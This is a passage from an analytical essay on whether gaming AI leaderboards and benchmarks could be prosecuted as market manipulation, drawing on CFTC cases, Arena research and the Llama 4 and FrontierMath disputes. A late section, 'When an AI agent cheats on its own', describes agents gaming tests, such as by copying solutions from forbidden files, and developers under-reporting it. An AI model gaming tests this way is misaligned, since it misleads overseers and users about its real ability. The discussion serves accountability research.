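Each of the fan's votes could be sincere, and Hungarian speakers ask questions in Hungarian every day, so the tactic resembles open-market manipulation more than a wash trade. It is harder to object only to false votes given a similar result from Oyarhoseini and colleagues, who found that adding nine carefully chosen battles changed the leader even when the higher-scoring model won all of them. Arena could limit the problem by grouping prompts and giving each group a fixed weight, which seems much more practical than having a court determine why someone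 wrote in Hungarian.

People can also vote to lower a rival's ranking. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, moving the leader down to second place took 557 votes, while moving the runner-up to first took 696. Whether the votes raise or lower a model shouldn't matter legally. Banks submitted false LIBOR figures that were too low as well as too high, and a vote against Alder's model is false if the voter preferred Alder's answer. These attacks may be hard to notice, because an attacker can lower a model's score through votes in other battles without ever voting against it.

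Some researchers who test Arena's defenses have stayed off the live site, Min and colleagues to avoid contaminating its records and Fleisig and colleagues for ethical reasons. The teams behind the two original experiments warned Arena about the weakness in August and September 2024. This caution was responsible, but it means the public still has no good measurement of how well Arena's live defenses work.

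Suppose a researcher casts 500 false votes on Arena's real site as an experiment. He plans to publish what he did, and he has no bet and no favorite model. His votes still break Arena's terms, and if they are in the score when Kalshi checks it at 10:00 a.m., someone may lose money because of them. An exception for good motives would be easy to abuse, because any cheat could claim to be doing research.

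A test done with Arena's advance permission would be better. The researcher could give Arena a list of his accounts, and Arena could remove their votes before it next published a score, so that nobody relied on a false score. Arena may not want to pay for a test that could embarrass it. Kalshi has a stronger reason to ask for one, because it is allowed to list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation.

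## Whether a ranking can be artificial

Arena can undo a false vote by deleting it and recalculating the scores. That doesn't work for selective disclosure, because every vote behind the published score may be honest. Calling the rank artificial then requires some idea of what it should have been.

### How courts look for an artificial price

The CFTC has the same difficulty under its four-part manipulation test, and its experts have two main ways of dealing with it. One is to compare prices. Suppose wheat normally costs 10 cents a bushel more in Chicago than in Kansas City, and the difference jumps to 40 cents in a week when one trader is buying heavily. An expert might call the extra 30 cents artificial.

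The other way to decide whether a price is artificial is to look at what caused it. In *Indiana Farm Bureau* (1982), the CFTC reasoned that a price is artificial if an illegitimate force affected it. The agency then doesn't have to calculate the right price, but it still has to explain why a force is illegitimate.

The CFTC failed to prove that a price was artificial in *CFTC v. Wilson*. Don Wilson's trading firm, DRW, held a large position in a thinly traded futures contract based on interest rates. The exchange set a settlement price every afternoon, which determined how much cash one side owed the other. When there were no trades, it used the bids entered in the last few minutes. In 2011 DRW repeatedly bid in those minutes, and the settlement price moved in its favor. The CFTC sued in November 2013.

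Wilson admitted that he wanted to move the price, but said the exchange had been valuing the contract wrongly. The exchange took its figures from ordinary private swaps, but its own contract had an extra advantage, because the side that was ahead received cash every day and could invest it without paying interest to the other side. Suppose the exchange's method valued the contract at $100 and DRW thought it was worth $104. A $102 bid would raise the settlement price, but it would also be a sincere offer, and anyone who thought it too high could accept it.

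Judge Richard Sullivan heard the case without a jury and ruled for DRW in December 2018. He refused to treat the price as artificial merely because DRW had influenced it, and the CFTC had no convincing evidence that the contract was worth less than DRW had bid. Wilson admitted that he wanted to influence the price, but Clifford Chance's *US court affirms economic realism and rejects CFTC bid* (2018) explains that this was not the specific intent the test requires.

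Aitan Goelman, a former CFTC enforcement director, titled a 2019 piece about the decision *Decision in DRW Makes It Even Harder For The CFTC To Prove Up Manipulation*. Mills and Dildei, two lawyers at Steptoe & Johnson, say the CFTC and other plaintiffs had already tried for several years to weaken or drop the requirement to prove an artificial price.

Clifford Chance expected the ruling's reasoning to apply to Rule 180.1, the CFTC's newer ban on fraud and manipulation, while Sullivan & Cromwell called that unclear in *CFTC v. Wilson* (2018). Whether it applies matters little for Carla, who cast false votes to win a bet, because the CFTC could rely on her deception, but it matters more for a bettor who moves a ranking with honest votes.

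### Three tests for a rank

No court seems to have applied *Wilson* to a leaderboard, but the arguments in the case suggest three ways to define an undistorted rank.

The removal test recalculates the ranking without the suspect conduct. This is much easier for a leaderboard than for wheat, because Arena has the votes and the formula. It could delete 300 votes and see the new order the same day. But deleting 300 honest votes would also change the scores, just as deleting DRW's bids would have changed the settlement price. The test is therefore useful only after someone has decided which votes are suspect.

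The rulebook test compares a model's rank with the rank it would have had if everyone had followed the operator's published rules. DRW would probably have passed, since the exchange's own method used bids. A person who votes from 50 accounts would fail, because Arena allows only one account per person.

Under the quality test, a ranking is artificial if it differs from the one the model deserves. DRW defended itself on similar grounds, saying its bids had moved the price closer to what the contract was worth. Oddly, if Carla's false votes happened to lift the best model from second place to first, the ranking would not be artificial under this test.

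### What researchers found on Arena

The evidence on private testing comes mainly from *The Leaderboard Illusion*, in which Singh and colleagues studied about two million battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. The team members who worked for Cohere, a company whose models Arena ranks, began the study after noticing that Arena seemed to show one of Cohere's models to users unusually rarely.

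To find unreleased models, they collected battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the codenamed models who had made them. They attributed 27 versions to Meta, ten to Google, one to the startup Reka and none to academic labs. Another 16 on Arena's vision leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. The counts are approximate, because a model can be wrong about its maker. Meta then made one model public, and it took second place, Singh and colleagues add in the abstract of the version presented at the NeurIPS conference. (That entry also differed from the model Meta released.)

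The researchers accused Arena of an undisclosed policy that favored a few large companies. Arena replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, including vision models, and said this was two to three times as many as it had tested for xAI or OpenAI. The four Cohere models tested on the main leaderboard were part of the researchers' own experiment.

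It is still disputed whether smaller labs knew they could test several versions of a model. The researchers say they learned of this only when they complained to Arena in November 2024. Arena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers may do so, which suggests that the existing policy did not make this very clear.

In March 2025 the researchers submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly objected that the margins of error, roughly ±21 points each, overlapped. With margins that wide, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time, so the experiment gives no reason to think that Arena's scores are less accurate than its margins imply. But it shows that a lab could gain four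 places by submitting the same model twice and keeping the better score.

The team also submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. Nine other models ranked between them. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large, so people probably preferred the higher-scoring version.

Another complaint was that some models appeared in battles more often than others. On its busiest day, a model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of all battles, compared with 3.3% for Reka. More battles give a model a more precise score and its developer more information about what users ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received 29.7% between them.

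Arena answered that it deliberately shows the best models more often because users prefer them, and that this is stated in its policy. It also said that open models accounted for 40.9% of battles, not the 8.8% in the paper. The figures differ mostly because the researchers counted fully open-source models separately from other open models. Fully open-source models accounted for 8.9% of battles in the May 2025 version, and adding the two groups gives 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

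Finally, "The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Arena had stopped or nearly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included 80% of the proprietary models and nearly 90% of the open ones. In its reply, Arena didn't dispute the 205 figure and promised to mark retired models clearly.

Removing a model can change the order of the others. The researchers simulated four models whose strengths varied by task, with most early battles on one task and most later ones on another. When one model left halfway through, the formula ranked the four in a different order than when it stayed. Something like this could happen on Arena, where the share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that was good at Russian but retired before the rise would get little credit for it. But nobody was cheating in this simulation,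 and it is hard to say whether the "natural" order is the one where the model stayed or the one where it left.

### How much luck adds to the best score

Luck inflates the best of several scores by an amount that depends on the standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in a score. The standard error is about half the margin of error that Arena publishes.

If all the versions are equally good and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the expected excess is the standard error multiplied by a number that grows slowly with the number of versions:

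| Versions tested | Multiplier | Expected excess if the standard error is 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 |

A standard error of 5 points means a margin of about ±10, and a model needs roughly 4,800 votes to reach it. On November 24, 2026, according to DeFi Rate, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the ranking that settles the betting contracts with 1,539 points, followed by the company's Gemini 4 Argon with 1,528 and Gemini 4 Neon with 1,523. Ten extra points from luck would have put Argon one point behind Carbon, or Neon five points ahead of Argon. There is no sign that Google's scores were lucky, but the effect is large enough to change the ranking.

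Arena itself estimated a similar boost, about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It called this minimal, although 11 points separated first and second place that November.

Singh and colleagues had suggested a much larger effect. Their paper gives inconsistent figures for it, about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objects in its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the result depended entirely on how much variation the researchers chose to put into their simulation. It also says they confused picking a version that is truly better with picking one that was merely lucky.

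The second objection is a good one. If the 27 versions really differ, typically by 10 points from their average, and the standard error is still 5, the winner's expected score would be about 22 points above the family's average. Only 4 or 5 of those points would be luck. The other 18 would be real, and helping a lab find its best version is a reasonable use of a leaderboard.

The calculation also assumes that each version's luck is independent. That is usually wrong on a static benchmark, because closely related models tend to get the same questions right and wrong. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 related versions might need only as much correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. On Arena, each version has its own battles. Yang and Chen examined 135,632 battles and found almost no correlation between the errors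 of models from the same company, so the figure of 10 points is about right for Arena.

The rate at which new votes dilute the excess follows a simple formula, as long as the model stays the same:

remaining excess = original excess × votes before release / all votes

The excess therefore halves once a model has as many new votes as old ones. For a model with 4,800 votes before release, cutting the excess from 10 points to 1 would take 43,200 new votes. Arena says the bias "quickly goes to zero", which is true for a popular model after a few months but not in its first week. Under its 2025 plan, Arena would have stopped calling a score provisional after 2,000 new votes, when about 7 of the 10 points would remain.

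Top scores can be too high even when nobody hides anything. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) studied SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark that OpenAI had abandoned. Two of the 173 models shared first place, at 79.2%. The researchers drew many smaller random samples of the problems, ranked the models on each, and measured how far each sample's winner beat its own score on the full set. From this they estimated that the leaders' scores were 0.9 percentage points too high. Seven of the record's 13 rises in 2025 were smaller than that.

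The correction was tested on 14 benchmarks by ranking models on half of each benchmark's questions and testing the winner on the other half. It reduced the average error in the winning score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. The corrected score is therefore useful to print beside the original, but it is a poor basis for an accusation, because a court that called every overstated score artificial would condemn most honest winners.

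### Selective disclosure under each test

Suppose Alder, the fictional lab from earlier examples, tests 27 equally good versions that would each score 1,520 with unlimited votes. The luckiest version scores 1,530. Alder releases it and hides the other scores.

The result of the removal test depends on what is wrong with Alder's conduct. If the problem is secrecy, Alder should have published all 27 scores, and its best would still be 1,530. If the problem is the number of tests, Alder should have entered only one version, which would have scored 1,520 on average. But nobody knows which version it would have entered or what score that version would have received. An expert could only estimate the score, much as one would estimate what the price of wheat would have been without a large buyer.

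The quality test works better here if quality means only what Arena's voters would think given enough votes. The right score is then 1,520, and Arena could estimate it by discarding the votes cast before release. But a competitor that entered one version and got lucky would also fail the test, so the test can show that Alder's score is too high but not whether the cause was selection or luck.

Under the rulebook test, Alder has done nothing wrong, because Arena allows private testing and a score of 1,530 is what its rules produce. Readers may still get a false impression of Alder's model. The remedy is a stricter rule, which would also change what counts as artificial.

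Singh and colleagues propose that Arena publish every score permanently and let each company test perhaps three versions at once. With a standard error of 5 points, choosing the best of three would inflate a score by about 4 points instead of 10. Under this limit, Alder would break a clear rule if it used a subsidiary to enter 24 more versions. Yang and Chen suggest that operators ask for the number of versions and a record showing that the company chose them before seeing any results. They warn that the declared number alone is weak evidence, since the company could leave some versions out.

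### Tuning a model to voters' tastes

A lab can also tune its model to voters' tastes by training it on Arena data. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, a training mixture with 30% Arena data raised a small Cohere model's win rate against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B from 23.5% to 42.7% on the ArenaHard test, which was most of the gain in the experiment.

Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI model as the judge, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect on anyone's Arena score. That is correct, although the researchers note that rankings on the test closely match Arena's. The experiment is good evidence that such training helps, but it only weakly indicates how much.

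They call the result overfitting, which means learning the peculiarities of a test at the expense of general ability. Their evidence is that the same models did no better on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, where scores fell from 66.5% with no Arena data to 65.9% with the most. But MMLU tests academic knowledge. A model that has learned to explain things more clearly wouldn't necessarily do better on it, so the comparison shows that the gain was specific but not that it was false.

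Arena has defended this kind of training, saying in a statement quoted by the technology news site The Decoder that helping models "optimize for millions of people's preferences" was positive. But *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that preference rankings measure how persuasive typical users find an answer to a typical question, not how well a model performs in long tasks with real consequences.

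Under the quality test, a court would have to choose between these views, which judges are poorly placed to do. Even Arena doesn't have a single answer, since it publishes one text ranking with style control and another without it.

The removal test is no more helpful. Alder would have scored lower without the training on Arena data, but the same is true of any training that worked. As in *Wilson*, an effect on the result isn't enough to make it artificial.

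Tuning doesn't break Arena's published rules either. The company has released battle data for researchers, and under the policy that Singh and colleagues describe, developers could ask for a fifth of the data involving their own models. A lab can hardly be manipulating the ranking just by learning from data that Arena gave it.

Memorizing answers is more troubling. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts Cohere received from Arena in December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January. Suppose 7.3% of Alder's battles use prompts it has seen before, and preparing answers to them raises its win rate on those battles from 50% to 60%. Its overall win rate rises by less than one percentage point, but that adds about 5 points to its Arena score, as much as the gap between second and third place in November 2026. Arena could prevent this by excluding repeated prompts from the calculation,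 which would be simpler than asking a court to separate memorization from learning.

### What the rulebook test leaves lawful

The rulebook test is the most workable of the three for a court, because a judge can usually decide from emails, account records and model files whether a person or company broke a published rule. The removal test can then measure the effect. If someone voted from 50 accounts, Arena could delete the extra votes, rerun the formula and report, for example, that the model had gained 12 points and two places. That would help a court set a penalty, and it avoids the question on which the CFTC lost in *Wilson*, which was what the price should have been.

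The drawback of this clarity is that much misleading conduct stays lawful. Under Arena's current rules, a lab could still test 27 versions and publish the best, train on past votes, and benefit from a lucky score while it lasted. The resulting rank wouldn't be artificial, though an advertisement based on such a score might still be deceptive.

Rules must also be precise enough to tell whether someone has broken them. The policy that Singh and colleagues criticized allowed Arena to retire a model if two newer ones existed in the same series "and/or" if more than three providers offered a better model at the same price or less. A company could read that policy in several ways. Vague wording helped the defense in the LIBOR cases against Connolly and Hayes, and it would help a lab defend itself too.

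A more serious weakness is that Arena writes the rules and also sells evaluations to the companies that must follow them. It could make a practice legitimate by permitting it. A law based on the rulebook test would therefore have to require operators to publish their rules in advance and apply them equally to customers and non-customers. It should also cover operators that break their own rules. If Arena secretly gave one company's model easier opponents than its policy allowed, the resulting rank would be artificial even though the company had done nothing wrong.

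## How intent to game a leaderboard could be proved

A lab can break a leaderboard's rules by accident, and it can work hard for a high score without cheating. Every AI company wants to rank well, so a prosecutor couldn't prove manipulation just by showing that a lab wanted a higher rank. Don Wilson admitted that he wanted to move a price and still won, because the CFTC couldn't show that he meant to create a false one. In a leaderboard case, a prosecutor would have to show that someone at the lab meant to mislead people about the model, or was reckless about misleading them.

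### What courts accept as evidence of intent

Defendants rarely confess, so juries usually infer intent from what the defendants did and said. Judge Kirsch (2025), in *United States v. Michael Nowak*, described a spoofing case with an unusual amount of such evidence. Michael Nowak ran JPMorgan's precious metals desk, and Gregg Smith sat next to him. They hardly disputed that their trades looked like spoofing, but argued that honest trading could look the same. A lab accused of gaming a leaderboard would also argue that honest conduct could look like gaming.

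In one set of 100 episodes, other traders filled 79% of the contracts in the orders Smith wanted to trade, but only 0.18% of those in his large orders on the other side of the market. A finance expert told the jury that this pattern made no economic sense if Smith had wanted to trade the large orders. Smith complained to a colleague when someone filled his fake orders. After JPMorgan's compliance staff warned the traders to stop spoofing, he said, "There goes the business." Nowak coached another colleague before a compliance review, saying, "Remember, every order we placed, we intended to trade." The jury convicted both men of fraud, spoofing and attempted manipulation, and the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, upheld the convictions in August 2025.

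A third trader, Christopher Jordan, admitted spoofing but told the FBI that he hadn't thought it was wrong. The trial judge kept that remark from the jury and explained that a conviction required Jordan to know what he was doing, not to know that it was illegal. The exchange's rules at the time banned manipulation without using the word "spoofing", but that didn't help his defense either. An AI company's employee would probably also fail with the defense that everyone in the industry did the same.

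Michael Coscia used a computer program to spoof. In *USA v. Michael Coscia*, Judge Ripple (2017) recounted the program designer's testimony that Coscia had asked for something that would act like a decoy. The program canceled the large orders after a few milliseconds, when someone began to fill them, or once the small order had gone through. When the CFTC asked Coscia under oath why the program treated large and small orders differently, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed," but the jury convicted him.

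Honest traders also cancel most of their orders. Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge* quotes the court's explanation that they cancel because of something that happens after they place the order, whereas a spoofer never intends anyone to fill it. This distinction works well for leaderboards. A lab that enters a version it hopes to release, then drops it because of a safety problem, is like the honest trader, while a lab that enters a version it has already decided never to release is more like Coscia.

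| Kind of evidence | Example from trading or product testing | What it might look like at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Koch's email asking for a price near $25 | A chat message saying "this one is only for Arena" |
| Conduct with no other business sense | Large orders that almost never filled | Training a chatty version that nobody plans to sell |
| Concealment | Nowak's coaching before the compliance review | Entering extra versions through a subsidiary |
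| Timing | Koch's purchases in the last four minutes of trading | Swapping in a special version just before a launch |
| Warnings | JPMorgan's order to stop spoofing | A researcher's memo reporting test answers in the training data |
| Software design | The cancellation rules in Coscia's program | Code that recognizes a benchmark and changes the model's settings, as Samsung's phone did |

Odd conduct will usually be weaker evidence of intent at a lab than on a trading desk. Labs train many versions of a model that they never sell, often because a later one is better, so an unsold version proves much less than a trader's orders that almost never fill. Training records could prove more if the lab keeps good ones, because they show what data went into a model, when, and who added it.

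### What Meta did with Llama 4

The best-known case of a substituted model began on April 5, 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. Meta's launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), claimed that Maverick offered a "best-in-class performance to cost ratio" and cited a score of 1,417 on Arena for "an experimental chat version". It didn't explain how that version differed from the downloadable one.

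The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version of Maverick ranked second, or fifth with Arena's correction for length and formatting. Testers soon found that Maverick behaved differently outside Arena, even when they used the instructions Meta recommended. In the battles that Arena then released, the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons.

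In the statement Willison reproduced, Arena faulted Meta for not making the customization clearer and said Meta's "interpretation of our policy" didn't match what Arena expected of companies. Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel called the entry a "chat optimized version we experimented with that also performs well on LMArena", according to a news report copied in the AI Incident Database.

By April 12, the version Meta actually released ranked 32nd on Arena. The Decoder cautioned that the gaps between models were often marginal, so a fall of 30 places probably exaggerates the difference in quality, though most readers see only the rank.

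Meta was also accused of training Llama 4 on test-set questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, replied that this was "simply not true and we would never do that." He blamed the uneven results on services that hadn't finished setting up the new models. That could explain why Maverick did worse on one website than another, but not its drop on Arena, where Meta had entered a different version.

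As he was leaving Meta, its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had raised its scores by using different models for different benchmarks, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he also said in the interview that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had been "really upset" and had sidelined the whole generative AI group.

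### Whether Meta meant to mislead anyone

The public record leaves little doubt that someone at Meta built a version of its model to please the people who judge chatbots. That isn't illegal by itself. It is harder to tell whether anyone meant readers to believe that the downloadable model had received the score.

Meta's announcement is good evidence of an intent to mislead. It used the experimental version's score to support a claim about Maverick's value for money, which makes sense only if the experimental and release versions perform about equally well. Meta also had many chances to learn that they didn't, since researchers attributed 27 private versions to it in the months before the launch. If an employee saw a low score for the release version and then approved the claim, a jury could reasonably infer an intent to mislead, but no public document shows that this happened.

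Meta's plans for the experimental version when it entered the leaderboard would also matter. If Meta had already decided not to release it, the entry closely resembles spoofing. If Meta was still deciding whether to release it, the entry looks more like ordinary testing, although Meta should have corrected its announcement once it decided.

Meta's main defense would be that the word "experimental" appeared both in the announcement and in the name Arena displayed, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". A company planning a deception would more likely have left the word out. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that the label was accurate, but points out that Meta didn't mention that the results weren't from the free model. A reader could easily take an experimental version to be an early copy of the free model.

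Arena's rules also help Meta. News reports at the time agreed that the rules didn't expressly forbid customized versions, and Arena's complaint about Meta's "interpretation" suggests that the policy could be read in more than one way. *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025) reports that later that month Arena said it published scores only for publicly released models. That statement is hard to reconcile with Arena's having listed the experimental version.

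Meta could also argue that any deception was bound to fail, because anyone could download Maverick and compare its answers with those on Arena, and people did so within days. But a launch gets most of its publicity in those same few days, which weakens this argument.

LeCun's remarks are less damaging than the headlines made them sound. He had said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, and witnesses generally have to testify from personal knowledge. He was also leaving after disagreements with the company about its research. His remark about using different models for different benchmarks may refer only to the substitution Meta had already partly disclosed. An investigator should treat his account as a reason to question the people who did the work.

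Meta reported that its Maverick model scored 69.8% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. When Epoch AI, a research group that tests models, ran the same test, Maverick scored 67%. Chance could explain a gap that small, so the result gives no sign that Meta misreported its score. But it can't show whether Meta trained on the questions, because memorized answers would have raised Epoch's result too.

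This record doesn't seem to prove specific intent to mislead, but recklessness is arguable because the risk that readers would credit Maverick with the 1,417 score was obvious. The missing evidence is in Meta's emails, which shareholders would have trouble getting. Under federal securities law, their complaint must make scienter at least as plausible as any innocent explanation before they can demand documents. The FTC could investigate before filing a complaint, and it could treat the advertising as deceptive without proving intent.

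If both Maverick scores had appeared on April 5, few people would have cared what Meta intended, and most of this argument would have been unnecessary. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in 2026, ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning test, published two scores for the model on the same day. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that it got 62.7% with the test's own software and 99.9% with OpenAI's. Because both scores were public, readers could see how much the software mattered.

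### Answers that leak into training data

Substituting a model requires someone to submit the wrong one, whereas contamination, in which a model absorbs a test's answers, can happen without anyone at the lab making a decision about that test.

The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 tasks taken from real problems in 12 public software projects. Volunteers had already fixed these problems, so both the questions and the answers were on the internet. Engineers who reviewed 138 tasks that an OpenAI model often failed found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also cited contamination as a reason for abandoning the benchmark.

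OpenAI first noticed its own models recalling information that the tasks didn't provide. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the information given. One required a setting called "edit_only", which the task never clearly asked for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which release of the software had introduced the setting.

Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, while the best published score had risen by only 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI described the reasoning behind just one of the 31, so memorization may account for far fewer of them, but even a few points would matter compared with a gain that small.

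OpenAI then had its GPT-5 model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced fixes or exact details for some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash did so for one after receiving only the task's identification number. Because GPT-5 could see the answers, OpenAI used a further model to check that it hadn't revealed too much.

Contamination at three competing labs suggests an accident, because all three train on public code and could have picked up these answers unintentionally. But OpenAI's method can show only that a model saw an answer, so it can't rule out that one lab added the answers on purpose.

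Evidence of purpose would have to come from inside the lab. Some benchmarks carry a canary string, an unusual run of characters that lets developers find copies of the test and filter them out of training data. Copies that this filter misses get into the training data by accident, but if an engineer turned the filter off for one benchmark, the lab would need to explain why.

After OpenAI's announcement in February 2026, no major developer could easily claim to be unaware of the problem. Ganhotra points out that in April OpenAI added a note to GPT-5.5's score on the successor test, SWE-Bench Pro, that labs had seen evidence of memorization, and that Anthropic included a similar footnote with Claude Opus 4.7. The footnotes prove that the companies knew about the problem, but they are also a defense because the companies disclosed it to readers. A footnote protects a lab better if it also gives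 the score without the suspect tasks.

OpenAI's withdrawal may have been self-interested. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that a contaminated test can inflate rivals' scores, especially those of open-model makers, so abandoning it might suit OpenAI. But the company also reported problems with its own model. A lab that investigates its scores, publishes embarrassing results and stops quoting the test is doing the opposite of what a reckless lab would do.

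### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, raised a different suspicion because OpenAI's contract gave it access to most of the answers. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to all the solutions except a planned set of 50.

Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know this. Epoch couldn't disclose OpenAI's involvement without OpenAI's permission. It asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Even then, Epoch didn't at first explain who owned the problems or who could see them. Most of the mathematicians had believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to a post described in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded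 independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

Access to the problems doesn't prove that OpenAI used them, and companies often keep commissioned work confidential for ordinary business reasons. A prosecutor would still see opportunity, concealment and convenient timing. OpenAI staff denied using the problems to guide the development of o3. In a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Epoch mentioned a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the material. A written agreement would have been much better evidence for both OpenAI and its critics.

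The held-back solutions allow a partial test. If OpenAI had trained on the answers it could see, its models should do better on those problems than on the rest. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the results for a later model, GPT-5.4 Pro:

| Problems | Solutions OpenAI had | Solutions held back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% solved (237 problems) | 42% solved (53 problems) |
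| Tier 4, the hardest | 25% solved (28 problems) | 55% solved (20 problems) |

Epoch found neither difference statistically significant, and on the hardest problems the model did better without the advantage. This is decent evidence against large-scale training on the answers, but it can't rule out a modest benefit. With only 53 held-back problems in the lower tiers, chance would be an unlikely explanation only if the gap reached roughly 15 points. OpenAI also had the text of those 53 problems and could have paid someone to solve them, though nothing suggests that it did. The results are for GPT-5.4 Pro, not o3, the model that the dispute was originally about.

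Epoch AI now discloses the arrangement on the page where people look up the scores. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and still has exclusive access to part of it. It also states that Epoch corrected errors affecting 42% of the problems in June 2026, which shows that a test can have serious flaws even when nobody is cheating.

### Accident, carelessness and design

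The choice between specific intent and recklessness matters most for contamination. The existing commodities rules concern prices, so the table shows how each standard would apply to a hypothetical rule against publishing misleading scores.

| What the lab did | Specific intent | Recklessness |
|---|---|---|
| Collected the answers by accident, despite reasonable filters | Not liable | Not liable |
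| Forgot to check one benchmark for leaks | Not liable | Not liable |
| Learned that the model could recite many of the answers, then published the score without a warning | Liable only if it wanted to mislead readers | Probably liable |
| Added the answers to the training data to raise the score | Liable | Liable |

A lab that forgot to check for leaks is like the auditors in *Hochfelder*. The Supreme Court ruled for them because the plaintiffs alleged only negligence. Ignoring one employee's vague worry about leaks wouldn't be reckless, but ignoring a report that named the benchmark and listed the memorized answers probably would be.

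The CFTC's older four-part test for manipulation wouldn't cover a lab that published the score despite such a report. WilmerHale's *The Commodity Futures Trading Commission Issues Sweeping New Rules to Prohibit Fraud* (2011) explains that the agency's Rule 180.2 keeps that test and that recklessness doesn't satisfy it. Even a lab that deliberately trained on the answers might escape liability if it wanted customers and never thought about the price of a betting contract. Rule 180.1 does apply to recklessness, but only in connection with a swap or another covered contract.

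Clifford Chance criticizes the CFTC for basing the recklessness standard in Rule 180.1 on cases about deceptive conduct, without discussing appeals court decisions that treated open-market trading differently. The criticism suggests a sensible limit on applying that standard to leaderboards. A lab can be reckless about whether a published score is misleading, but it makes little sense to call it reckless for testing several versions or training on past votes, since those acts are wrong only if their purpose is. The draft ban described earlier makes much the same distinction.

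### When an AI agent cheats on its own

In 2026, reports described AI agents that gamed tests without being told to, for example by looking for the answers instead of solving the problems. A developer can cause this without wanting it, because training that rewards an agent for passing tests also rewards any trick that passes them.

The law doesn't treat software as having a guilty state of mind, so a court would look at the people who built the agent, ran the test and published the score. Coscia's program did the spoofing, but he had asked for a decoy. If a developer told an agent to find the answer file, blaming the agent would be no defense. Without such an instruction, the first incident is probably an accident.

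The developer's position changes once it knows how its agent got its score. Suppose an agent made by Alder, the fictional lab, passes 400 of the 500 tasks in a coding test, a score of 80%. On Monday an engineer reads the logs and reports that in 40 of the tasks it passed, the agent copied the solution from a file it wasn't supposed to open. If it would have failed all 40 otherwise, its real score was 72%. On Thursday Alder advertises 80% and says nothing about the logs.

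Alder would find it very hard to deny recklessness if the people who approved the advertisement had read the report. If only the engineer had read it, recklessness would be harder to prove. Courts generally look for at least one person whose knowledge counts as the company's, and they disagree about what to do when one employee knew the facts and another made the statement. The outcome could therefore depend on records of who received the report.

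Knowing that agents sometimes cheat shouldn't be enough to prove intent, because every developer now knows this and no score would be safe to publish. The developer should have to know, or have strong reason to suspect, that this agent cheats on this kind of test often enough to change the result. But Alder couldn't protect itself by telling its engineers to stop reading the logs, because criminal courts can treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it.

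Some shortcuts are legitimate. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a FrontierMath problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the paper. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that the rules allow models to look up mathematical papers, so OpenAI had no reason to hide the search. If a test's rules don't mention outside sources, a developer can honestly believe that a search like this is allowed, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove otherwise.

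## Whether legal liability would deter gaming

A law against gaming is useful only if it changes what people do. Economists often assume that offenders weigh costs against benefits, an approach Gary Becker applied to crime in 1968. On that assumption, someone will leave a leaderboard alone if:

cost of gaming + (chance of punishment × penalty) > expected gain

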